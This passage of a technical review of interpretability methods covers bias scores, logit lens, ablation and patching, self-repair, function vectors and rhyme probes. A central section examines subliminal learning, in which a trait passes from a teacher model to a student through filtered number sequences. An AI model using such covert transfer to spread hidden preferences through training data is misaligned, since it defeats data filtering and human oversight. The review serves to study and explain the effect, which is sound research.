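The prompted score has an advantage over the embedding-based one because it measures the model's output, which includes the effect of every layer. Bai and colleagues also wrote the decision tasks to match the stereotypes in the association tasks, the kind of alignment that made such a difference for WinoBias. Even so, larger models tended to show stronger associations, but the bias in their decisions had no apparent relation to size.

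Later work is divided on whether a model's bias carries over to its applications. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarizes earlier studies as finding weak links when developers fine-tune a model for a task and stronger ones when they only prompt it. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics for the pre-trained model and the prompted task, and found that biases can transfer. Much of this literature also treats a model's preference for stereotypical over less stereotypical sentences as intrinsic bias. That preference is a property of the model's output probabilities, so evidence about it bears only indirectly on angles between embeddings. Such scores have a similar weakness, though, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an intrinsic score can change without changing a model's later behaviour.

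The choice of vectors and text also matters. According to *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found in 2022 that a measure computed on a model's internal representations reflected debiasing more faithfully than WEAT. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that linear probes detected bias with an AUC of 1.0 (chance is 0.5) in counterfactual tests, but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text. The paper offers this gap as one reason intrinsic scores predict behaviour in use so poorly.

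Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, derived steering vectors for how competent a model represents its user to be, and verified in several open-weight models that intervening with these vectors changes behaviour in a question-answering task and a hiring task. They then found that a user's gender, race and socioeconomic status shift the same representation, even where tests of the outputs detect no disparity between groups. The steering experiments establish that the representation can influence decisions, but not whether the shifts from a user's demographic attributes are large enough to do so in ordinary use.

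## Animal and number tokens: four measurements of one link

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one language model to another through training data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the best-known case, a model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too. One proposed explanation is that the output vectors of "owl" and certain numbers overlap. Researchers have since examined that link with cosines, readouts and interventions, so the three methods can be compared directly on the same tokens.

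Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. According to Anthropic's description of the method, they create a teacher by prompting or fine-tuning a model to have a trait. The teacher generates number sequences, code or step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers remove anything that refers to the trait. They then fine-tune the original model on the rest to produce the student. Students trained on numbers from a teacher prompted to love a particular animal named that animal as their favourite more often than the original model did, and more often than a student trained on numbers from an unprompted teacher.

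### The entanglement hypothesis

*It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus et al., 2025) proposed that some pairs of tokens are entangled, meaning that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. On this account, a teacher told to love owls gives "owl" a higher probability even while it writes numbers. This also raises the probability of numbers entangled with "owl", such as "087", so they appear more often in the training data. A student trained on this data learns to give "087" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "owl".

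They expect entanglement because of the softmax bottleneck. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a final state with only a few thousand coordinates, so it can't set all the logits independently. If the final state moves by a small step η along the unembedding vector of "owl", the logit of "087" changes by

η (u₀₈₇ · u_owl)

The two logits rise together whenever this dot product is positive. The space has too few dimensions for all token vectors to be perpendicular, so some overlap is unavoidable.

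Zur and colleagues' evidence came mainly from prompts. They told Qwen-2.5 7B Instruct to love owls, asked for its favourite animal, and noted which number tokens had the highest probability in its answer. In the reverse test, they told the model to love the number 087, and "owl" rose from 1% probability to become one of the five most likely tokens. With the number 23, "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. This subliminal prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, and the two methods shared several successes and failures. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more frequent in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals.

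None of these tests measured the angle between the two output vectors or changed either vector. In the prompting test, the number is part of the input and passes through every layer before the model answers. The bottleneck argument concerns only the output layer, so the test can succeed for reasons unrelated to that argument.

The bottleneck doesn't force large overlaps either. If the vectors of 1,000 number tokens pointed in random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the closest to "owl" would have a cosine of only about 0.05. If all vectors had the same length, a step that raised the logit of "owl" by 10 would raise the logit of that number token by 0.5. The jump of "cat" from 1% to 90% corresponds to a rise of about 6.8 logits. With an overlap of 0.05, the logit of "23" would have to rise by about 136 to produce that jump. An effect this large therefore requires either vectors much closer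 than chance would give or some route through the earlier layers.

Two results from training also suggest that single tokens are not the whole explanation. When Zur and colleagues let a GPT-4.1 nano teacher use only tokens with a probability above 5%, owl transfer succeeded about 28% of the time instead of 60%. Unlikely tokens contributed, but much of the effect remained without them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) cites the original finding that shuffling the numbers within responses destroys the signal. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so frequency alone can't transmit the preference.

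In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They prompted each model with "you love" and a number, and divided each animal's probability by its probability after an empty prompt. At least one number raised this ratio above 1 for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-tuned model, but for only one animal in the base model. The two models have nearly the same output vectors (their unembedding matrices had a correlation of 0.979), so the cosines between tokens can hardly explain the difference. The base model may not treat "you love 23" as an instruction. Chauhan and Shah suggest a neutral control prompt, such as "the number is 23", to separate following instructions from a specific response to preferences, but did not run it.

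Chauhan and Shah also found a flaw in the ratio. The prompt seemed to affect rare animals more strongly, but the analysis compared log(P_prompt / P_empty) with log P_empty. The same term appears in both quantities with opposite signs, so they would correlate negatively even if the two probabilities were unrelated. When they used the plain difference in probability instead, the share of variance explained by an animal's baseline probability fell from 69.9% to 9.3%. The difference has its own bias, because it stays small for any animal that remains unlikely.

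### Four measurements on Llama

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) measured the link in four ways in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The study covered 18 animals and the 1,110 tokens of one to three digits in Llama's vocabulary. Each prompt told the model to love an animal or a number, asked for its favourite animal, and started the reply with "My favorite animal is the". The models' weights stayed fixed.

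The first measurement tested whether the outputs vary together. For each animal, Velmurugan took the log-probability of every number when the model was set to love the animal, and the log-probability of the animal when the model was set to love each number. The score is the correlation between these two sets of log-probabilities across all numbers, averaged over the animals.

The second measurement, static similarity, correlates the cosine between the animal's and the number's unembedding vectors with the animal's log-probability when the model is prompted to love the number.

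For the third measurement, a readout, Velmurugan applied the logit lens to the last token position at each layer and tested whether, across numbers, the animal's score there correlated with its final log-probability. The summary score is the area under the curve (AUC) of this correlation over the model's depth, scaled to be effectively an average.

The fourth measurement was activation patching, which tests whether the state at the last position controls the answer. Before seeing any results, Velmurugan chose 256 three-digit numbers at random and grouped them into 128 pairs. Within each pair, each number's prompt served once as the donor and once as the recipient. The patch copied the residual stream vector at the last position from the donor run into the recipient run, and the remaining layers ran as usual.

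To measure which prompt the answer followed, let z be the animal's logit minus the average logit of the other 17 animals. At each depth and for each animal, Velmurugan fitted

z(patched) = α + β z(donor) + γ z(recipient) + error

The answer follows the donor completely if β is 1 and γ is 0, and the patch has no effect if β is 0 and γ is 1. For example, if "owl" scores 3 in the donor run and 1 in the recipient run, its score in the patched run should be 2.6 when α = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.2.

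An earlier version of the analysis subtracted the recipient's score from both the donor's score and the patched score, and it failed a check with shuffled donors. Both differences contained the recipient's score, so they correlated even when the donor was the wrong one. If the patched score follows the true donor exactly and all scores vary equally and independently, a wrong donor still gets a slope of 0.5. The regression instead includes the recipient's score as a separate term, and with this change shuffled donors had coefficients near zero. Velmurugan made the change before collecting the data for the main comparison.

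| | 8B | 70B | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between outputs | 0.109 | 0.085 | −0.024 (−0.056 to 0.009) |
| Correlation of cosine with behaviour | 0.188 | 0.108 | −0.080 (−0.127 to −0.035) |
| Readout AUC | 0.259 | 0.269 | 0.010 (−0.028 to 0.045) |
| Donor-control AUC | 0.254 | 0.540 | 0.286 (0.272 to 0.300) |

The cosine was a weak predictor of behaviour even in the smaller model. The correlation was 0.188 in the 8B model, which corresponds to about 3.5% of the variance in behaviour, and 0.108 in the 70B model, which corresponds to about 1.2%. It was lower in the 70B model for 14 of the 18 animals. Part of the correlation was not specific to the animal. After Velmurugan subtracted the average correlation obtained with the other animals' vectors, 0.155 remained in the 8B model and 0.046 in the 70B model.

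Donor control rose for all 18 animals. The donor coefficient β at each depth shows where the two models differ:

| Share of layers already run | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | about 0.90 | about 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.001 | 0.038 | 0.592 | 0.780 | 0.974 |
| 70B | 0.007 | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.984 |

These coefficients measure how early the state at the last position determines the answer, not how strongly numbers affect the choice of animal. In the early layers, information about the number in the system message has not yet reached the last position. Later layers can still read the number from the recipient's prompt, so the patch has no effect. After the last layer, the state at this position fully determines the next token, so β has to be close to 1 in any model. The higher AUC in the 70B model therefore means that the information reaches the last position at a smaller fraction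 of the model's depth, but the effect of numbers on the choice of animal may be no larger than in the 8B model.

The 70B model has 80 layers and the 8B model has 32, so half depth is layer 40 in the 70B model and layer 16 in the 8B model. Velmurugan doesn't claim that the 70B model transfers control at an earlier layer in absolute terms. But the number of layers left to run doesn't explain the difference between the models, because with eight left in each, β was 0.948 in the 70B model and 0.592 in the 8B model.

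The logit lens did not detect this change when it occurred. In the 70B model, the donor state already had most of the control over the answer at half depth, but the lens correlation reached half of its final value only at a depth of 0.738. The state contained information that determined the answer before comparing it with the output vectors could reveal that information. This is the reverse of the more familiar problem, in which a probe finds information that the model doesn't use.

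The controls make it unlikely that general disruption of the model explains the effect. Copying a state into its own run changed nothing, and matching the patched results with the wrong animals' scores gave AUCs between −0.072 and 0.015. But the patch replaced the whole vector, so the results don't show which part of it links the number to the animal.

### Numbers with several tokens

Llama stores a number such as 087 as a single token, but the Qwen3 models split it into three digits. Its log-probability is then a sum in which each digit depends on the ones before it:

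log p(087) = log p(0) + log p(8 | 0) + log p(7 | 08)

Velmurugan repeated the first measurement, the correlation between outputs, on two small Qwen3 models, using 1,000 three-digit strings. The correlation was −0.050 in the model with 0.6 billion parameters and −0.048 in the one with 1.7 billion, so the weak positive association in Llama did not reappear. Qwen3 and Llama split numbers differently, but they also differ in size, architecture and training data, so the splitting may not explain the different results.

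Combining numbers of different lengths can even reverse the sign of the correlation, depending on how the researcher scores them:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | −0.098 | −0.162 |
| Average per token | 0.097 | 0.233 |
| Average per token, standardized within each length | −0.049 | −0.032 |

An invented example shows how this happens. After "My favorite animal is the", any digit is unlikely, but once the model has written one digit, another is much more likely. Suppose the first digit has a log-probability of −12 and each further digit −2. Suppose also longer numbers in the prompt make the animal slightly more likely, for a reason unrelated to which number it is.

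| Digits | Sum for the number | Average per token | Log-probability of the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | −12 | −5.0 |
| 2 | −14 | −7 | −4.8 |
| 3 | −16 | −5.3 | −4.6 |

All numbers of the same length have the same scores here, so no number has a special link with the animal. But the sum correlates negatively with the animal's probability and the average correlates positively, both entirely because of length. Velmurugan recommends comparing numbers of the same length or adjusting for length.

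### Changing the output vectors

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, tested the role of output vectors by editing them. Madl trained a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven", then trained a student to match the teacher's probabilities on random text, leaving the favoured token out of the training loss. In Pythia-410M, a small open model, the student's probability for this token still rose from about 0.00007 to 0.5. The other tokens that rose most, such as "eight" and "nine", tended to have output vectors similar to the favoured token's. Across the vocabulary, the rank correlation between this similarity, measured by cosine, and the rise in logit was 0.44.

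Madl then made the favoured token's output vector perpendicular to those of its closest neighbours. The token's probability fell below 0.001, whereas an equivalent edit using random directions had no effect. The first edit also shortens the vector, which could lower the logit on its own. In a second test, Madl therefore kept the student's hidden states fixed and replaced the token's output vector with 27 alternatives whose cosines with the neighbours were known in advance. Training had tended to raise the logit more for alternatives with higher cosines (a rank correlation of 0.73). In the much larger Pythia-6.9B, the correlation was 0.62.

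Cosine similarity predicts the result well here because only the output layer lies between the vectors and the result. Training the student to favour the neighbours moves the final state towards their vectors, which also raises the scores of tokens with similar vectors. Dot products correctly measure this direct effect. In Velmurugan's experiment, by contrast, the number had to pass through the whole network before it could affect the animal.

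The cosine was much worse at predicting which tokens would transfer most. In six hand-picked pairs on a Qwen model, the token with the closer neighbours always transferred more strongly. Madl then drew 50 tokens per model without looking at their neighbours, and the rank correlation between closeness and transfer was −0.17 on Qwen and 0.16 on Pythia. The edits show that the effect needs the overlap between vectors, but a token with more overlap doesn't necessarily have a larger effect.

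Madl also tested preferences for particular digits, using number sequences as training data and again leaving the favoured digit out of the loss. The digit's probability rose about 110-fold, but only to 0.017. Editing the output vector removed this rise, while the random edit did not. Madl calls the effect small and doesn't claim that entanglement is the main cause of transfer in this setting. The test also differs from the owl experiment, where the preference has to pass from numbers to an animal. Here, 36 of the 40 tokens closest to the favoured digit were other numbers, so the training data consisted largely of its neighbours.

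### What happens during training

Subliminal learning changes a model's weights, whereas the prompting experiments don't. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues studied the training itself in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2026) and concluded that subliminal learning doesn't require entanglement across the vocabulary. They attribute the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different next tokens. For example, an owl-loving and a cat-loving teacher might agree on nearly every digit of a sequence but differ on one. Leaving the divergence tokens out of the training loss removed most of the transfer.

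Other findings from the same work also conflict with the original hypothesis. As Madl describes them, the transfer still occurred after the most entangled tokens were removed from the data, and also when the teacher always wrote its most probable token. The student therefore doesn't need to see the unlikely tokens that Zur and colleagues considered important. Training one early layer was also enough for the transfer, so the output vectors don't have to change, although the model still uses them to produce its answer.

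The two accounts partly answer different questions. The divergence-token account identifies which training examples matter, but doesn't explain why a changed digit makes a student like owls. Both accounts can also apply to the same model. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* (2026) examines the transfer of a preference for particular answer letters in multiple-choice tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, ignoring divergence tokens cut the transfer fourfold, and the geometry of entanglement predicted which letters transferred most strongly.

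*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of what the student learns. The system prompt shifts the teacher's residual stream, on average, by some vector, and fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's residual stream in a similar direction. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost no preference transferred. In the trained student, resetting the component along the learned direction to its value in the original model removed more than half of the preference.

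The cosine between the teacher's and the student's vectors isn't enough to show that a trait has transferred. When Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors, the students learned those vectors but acquired no recognizable trait. Conversely, Hadley and Gultepe found that students of prompted teachers had strong animal preferences even though the students' activation changes weren't clearly aligned with the animal's steering vector. They computed that vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the teacher's own prompt. The two studies may therefore disagree only because they compared the students with different vectors.

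The link between a single number and an animal can be weak if training adds up many small effects. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) scored each response by how much more likely it was under the teacher's biased prompt than under neutral prompts. This score correlated only weakly, at 0.05 to 0.27, with how far a single training step on that response moved the student towards the trait. They then sorted the responses into ten groups by score and trained a separate student on each. After 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging also helps explain the higher figures, because it removes much of the noise in single examples.

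Transfer also depends on how the student learns. Most of these studies use LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen student's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32, but only to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. At rank 32, the preference was only 12.9% when they left out the system prompt during the test. Every student started with the same output vectors, so the initial cosines can't explain these differences.

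Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe's Llama-3.1-8B students chose the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe tuned their training settings separately for each model, which may account for some of the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, even a complete explanation of how Llama 3.1 responds to number prompts might not apply to its training.

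Velmurugan compared the prompting measurements with training outcomes that Blank and colleagues had released for 16 animals. The rank correlation with transfer was 0.56 for the cosine-based score and only 0.11 for donor control. Neither correlation was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A steering score from Blank and colleagues correlated more strongly, at 0.77. Patching and steering are both interventions, but patching shows when a number in the prompt controls the answer, while the steering score measures whether the teacher's own shift can make the original model prefer the animal. The steering test is much closer to what the student learns.

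## The logit lens compared with ablation and steering

In Velmurugan's experiment on the 70B Llama model, patching showed that a state controlled the answer well before the logit lens could detect the link between number and animal. McGrath and colleagues had found a similar disagreement for whole layers in 2023. They measured the importance of each layer of a model by unembedding the layer's output and by ablating it, and the two measures correlated poorly in all but the late layers.

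### Layers that compensate for an ablation

The model was a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, with 32 layers. The 1,209 prompts called for facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. Let i be the token that the intact model ranks first, aₗ the output of attention layer l at the last position, and σ the number by which the final normalization divides the stream in the intact run. Importance by unembedding is

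Δ_unembed(l) = (uᵢ − ū) · (g ⊙ aₗ) / σ

where ū is the average unembedding vector and g the learned gain, which multiplies each coordinate. Subtracting ū removes the arbitrary shift at the output layer. This is direct logit attribution, so it measures the layer's direct effect. Importance by ablation measures the total effect:

Δ_ablate(l) = logitᵢ(with aₗ replaced) − logitᵢ(intact)

Both logits are again relative to the average logit. The researchers replaced a layer's output with the same layer's outputs on 15 other prompts. They computed both measures for MLP layers too. A layer that supports the answer has a positive Δ_unembed and a negative Δ_ablate.

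For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation may also remove something that later layers use. In early layers, ablation instead had large total effects, although the layers had almost no direct effect. The two measures agreed best near the end of the model, where few later layers remain to respond to the ablation.

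To find the cause, McGrath and colleagues recomputed the direct effect of every later layer after each ablation. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect. The late MLPs tend to lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that supported the token was ablated.

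An invented example shows how the two responses can hide most of a layer's direct effect:

| Contribution to the answer's logit | Intact | First attention layer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Late MLPs | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Everything else | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.4 |

Removing the layer has a direct effect of −2.0 but a total effect of only −0.6, because the later attention layer adds 0.6 and the MLPs subtract 0.8 less. The later layers restore 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues measured about the same share in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how later layers responded to the ablation. Attention layers supplied most of the compensation when earlier layers were ablated, but by layer 23 MLPs supplied almost all of it.

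Each response distorts a different measure. The 0.6 comes from a replacement that was not needed in the intact run, because the layer itself supplied that part of the answer. Ablation therefore understates the layer's role. The 0.8 is part of the layer's output that the MLPs cancel even without ablation, so it never reaches the prediction and unembedding overstates the layer's role. Neither measure alone can distinguish the two cases.

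This Chinchilla model compensates even though it was trained without dropout, so something else must cause the effect, at least in this case. Earlier researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate because dropout randomly disables parts of them during training.

### Self-repair in single attention heads

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and removing all of them is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single heads, on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the difference between the total change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

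self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model made up for almost none of the removed head's contribution, and sometimes for more than all of it, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect on a token had no clear relation to the effect of ablating the head on that token. A fixed correction such as "add back 70%" would therefore fail on individual predictions.

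Self-repair appeared even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer comes after the ablated head. The final normalization is responsible, because its scale factor S is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the answer usually points partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream to a new scale S′, and the normalization then enlarges everything that is left:

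Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15, and ablating it changes the normalization scale so that the remaining logit is multiplied by 1.02. The logit becomes 1.02 × (15 − 0.5) = 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Direct logit attribution does not capture this effect because it holds the scale fixed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization may account for about 30% of self-repair. Some of the rest comes from small sets of MLP neurons that erase earlier output, and these sets differ between prompts.

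### Components that erase earlier output

Erasure can also make a head look important when it is not. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. To track its output b through the network, they measured how much of it each later state z contained:

projection ratio = (z · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. In the third layer it fell to 0.12, and six of that layer's eight attention heads removed about 91% of the output. When the researchers hid the first head's output from these six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six had been responding to that output.

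Direct logit attribution assigns the first head a contribution for its output and the later heads an opposite one. Across ordinary text, the two contributions had a correlation of −0.70. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But its attributed contribution was the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, so it did not depend on the prompt. By contrast, four other heads with high attributions lost them under the same test. The sum over all components is still correct, but it is a mistake to read one term as that component's role. Janiak and colleagues studied one unusual head in a small model, so the result shows that such errors occur but not how often.

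Cancellation is common. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) added up the contributions of single MLP neurons and attention channels in 18 models. The contributions that lowered the predicted token's logit summed to a median of seven times the net contribution. Counting contributions by absolute size makes a prediction seem to depend on thousands of components, while dividing by the net leaves dozens. In Oskin's main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small, eight components were enough to reproduce a prediction when every other component at that position was set to zero, whereas eight random components failed in all 115 tests. Direct attribution that accounts for cancellation can thus identify components that pass a causal test, but the researcher still has to run the test.

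### Function vectors

With steering, a researcher can apply the logit lens to the steering vector, list the tokens with the highest logits, and check whether those tokens explain the vector's effect. Function vectors are a good test case because their effect is easy to define.

A language model that sees a few examples such as "hot: cold, tall: short" will continue with antonyms. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for a vector that carries the task. They averaged each attention head's output at the end of many such prompts. They then ran the model on prompts with scrambled answers, inserted one head's average output at a time, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The function vector for task t is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects across tasks:

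v_t = Σ ā_{h,t}  over the selected heads h

The vectors for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, came from ten selected heads. Adding a task's vector about a third of the way through the model raised average accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts that contained no examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word *x*, it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym within five tokens 68% of the time, compared with 0.3% without the vector.

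The logit lens often showed words that were possible answers to the task. But when Todd and colleagues built a vector from this vocabulary alone, the result did not work as a function vector.

The reason is that, apart from normalization, adding a fixed vector v to the residual stream directly changes token i's logit by uᵢ · v, whatever the prompt. An antonym vector could directly raise "cold", "short" and every other common antonym, but it would raise each by the same amount after "hot" as after "tall". To pick the right one, later layers have to combine the vector with the word in the prompt. Todd and colleagues' results support this. Adding the vector in late layers had almost no effect on accuracy, even though its direct effect would be the same at any layer.

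### Steering where the lens finds no answer

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared steering with the logit lens on a larger scale, across 12 tasks and six models. The tasks included naming capitals, forming past tenses and giving the first letter of a word. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each task had eight templates, such as "The capital of X is" and "capital(X) =".

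Nadaf's function vectors are simpler than Todd and colleagues'. Each is the average state at the last token of 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the average for the same questions without examples. Nadaf added the vector to the residual stream on prompts without examples, tried many layers and strengths, and recorded the best accuracy. Testing each template's vector on all the other templates gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 in all.

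Nadaf applied the logit lens to the bare prompts at every layer and checked whether the correct token was among the top ten. Each of the 72 combinations of task and model counted as steerable if steering accuracy was above 0.10, and as decodable if the lens score was above 0.10 at its best layer. Nadaf expected to find tasks that were decodable but not steerable. Only 3 combinations were, while 10 were steerable but not decodable. For capitals on the base version of Llama, the best vector reached an accuracy of 0.88, but the lens score never exceeded 0.056.

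Nadaf concludes that function vectors act through parts of the state that the unembedding cannot read. The comparison doesn't establish this, because the lens was applied to runs without steering. On the bare capital prompts, Llama answered only 8% of questions correctly. At the last layer, the lens returns the model's own next-token prediction, so a low score there means that the unsteered model was not about to name the capital. Adding the vector changed that prediction, but the state before an intervention need not contain the intervention's result.

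Nadaf also applied the lens to the steered runs, which is the more relevant test. For capitals on Llama, the highest lens score at any later layer was 0.078, although steering accuracy reached 0.88. These figures can't both describe the next token, because the lens at the last layer would rank the correct token highly whenever the model was about to produce it. Steering accuracy counts the answer if it appears anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens score measures only one particular token in the next position. The model may have written something else first, or a differently tokenized form of the answer. The same problem affects Nadaf's suggestion that function vectors work differently in different model families, which rests partly on the finding that steering made answers readable through the lens in Mistral (for object colours, the score rose from 0.01 to 0.92) but hardly changed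 the scores for the steerable-only tasks in Llama and Gemma.

The number of cases also depends on how one counts:

| Count | Steerable only | Readable only |
|---|---|---|
| Nadaf's main result | 10 | 3 |
| Stated rule, with steering accuracy averaged over templates | 9 | 8 |
| Nadaf's tuned-lens check | 14 | 2 |

The paper's rule is to average accuracy over the eight templates, but the main result matches the accuracy of the best template. Applying the rule to the paper's tables removes most of the asymmetry. The 14 cases in the tuned-lens check apparently include four more for one task, reversing the sentiment of a phrase. The main result scores this task by whether the state leans towards positive or negative words. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a threshold of 0.10 means little. Without that task, the rule gives 9 steerable-only and 5 readable-only cases. Nadaf also claims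 that steering accuracy was at least as high as the lens score for every task on every model, but in the full results the lens score is higher in 12 of the 72 combinations, six of them sentiment reversals.

Nadaf tried two stronger decoders on the unsteered states. The first, a simplified tuned lens that could rescale and shift each coordinate, made the answer readable in only 1 of the 14 cases. Nadaf calls this a conservative test, but a restricted decoder's failure is weak evidence that information is absent. The second, a small neural network trained to predict the answer, recovered 5 of the 10 main cases. One of these was the first letter on instruction-tuned Gemma, where the network's top-ten accuracy was 0.91, compared with 0.35 for a control network trained on shuffled answers.

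Three of the five remaining cases concern object colours. The task has only about eight colours, so ten guesses can cover nearly all of them, and the control scored as well as the real network. This test could hardly have detected colour information even if it was there. The network was also an unreliable test for tasks in which almost every question has its own answer, because most test answers never occurred in its training data. For past tenses on the base version of Mistral, it scored 0 where the plain logit lens scored 1.

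Nadaf's results for the vectors themselves are more convincing, because they don't depend on the unsteered runs. Even for tasks with steering accuracy above 0.90, the 50 tokens that a vector favoured most were largely meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber". On average, at most 3.5% of them were correct answers to any question in the task. A researcher who judged the vectors by these tokens would have discarded ones that worked.

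### Cosine similarity and transfer

Each task had eight vectors, one per template, so Nadaf could also test whether a vector transfers better to a template whose own vector is similar. Across all pairs, cosine similarity hardly predicted transfer accuracy, with correlations from −0.20 to 0.13 depending on the model. A smaller study by Nadaf had found a correlation of −0.57, but it covered only three tasks, and steering barely worked on two of them.

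The task a pair came from explained 40% to 58% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine raised this by at most 1.1 percentage points. This regression measures only what the cosine explains within a task, but the correlations over all pairs were also weak, so there was no strong relation between tasks either.

A vector's accuracy on its own template predicted its accuracy on other templates much better than its similarity to their vectors did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. For capitals on Llama, the vector from "The capital of X is" had an accuracy of 0.86 on its own template, while the one from "X's capital city is" had only 0.22. A weak vector stays weak on other templates even when it points in nearly the same direction as their vectors.

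Results varied around the average. The correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59 for object colours on instruction-tuned Mistral, but −0.35 for the first letter on base Llama. A researcher would have to measure transfer to find out which pattern applies, and would then no longer need the cosine.

### Readable information that the model does not use

The opposite mismatch occurs when a readout detects information that has little influence on the output. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this mismatch in rhyming couplets, testing whether a model chooses the rhyme at the line break, before starting the second line. For example, after "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

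Researchers trained linear probes to predict the final word of the second line from the model's state at the line break. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the probes were much more accurate at the line break than at the first words of the second line, even though those words are closer to the rhyme. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did. The state at the line break therefore seemed to encode a planned rhyme.

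Ma and Rui then patched in the line-break state from a couplet with a different rhyme. This redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B (95% interval 48% to 78%), but had almost no effect at any layer in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. In those two models, patching the last word of the first line redirected the rhyme at every layer, so they were evidently still taking the rhyme from "fright" itself when they reached the end of the second line. Steering vectors gave the same pattern of results.

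The information may be at the line break simply because the line break attends to the preceding word, which would put something about that word's sound into its state whether or not later computation needs it. The near-zero effect shows that a successful probe was a poor guide to what determined the rhyme. It does not prove that these models could never use the information, since the original word remained available and may have outweighed the patch. The patching experiments used only five pairs of prompts per model, but the difference between the two positions was far larger than the uncertainty.

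In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, none of which had a measurable effect alone. Patching only the path from the rhyme word through these heads to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of samples, about 90% of the rate achieved by patching the whole state.

Models other than language models can also contain information they don't use. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves Sudoku and mazes. Linear probes could read many properties of the puzzles from the network's states, but ablating the corresponding directions often had no more effect than ablating random ones.

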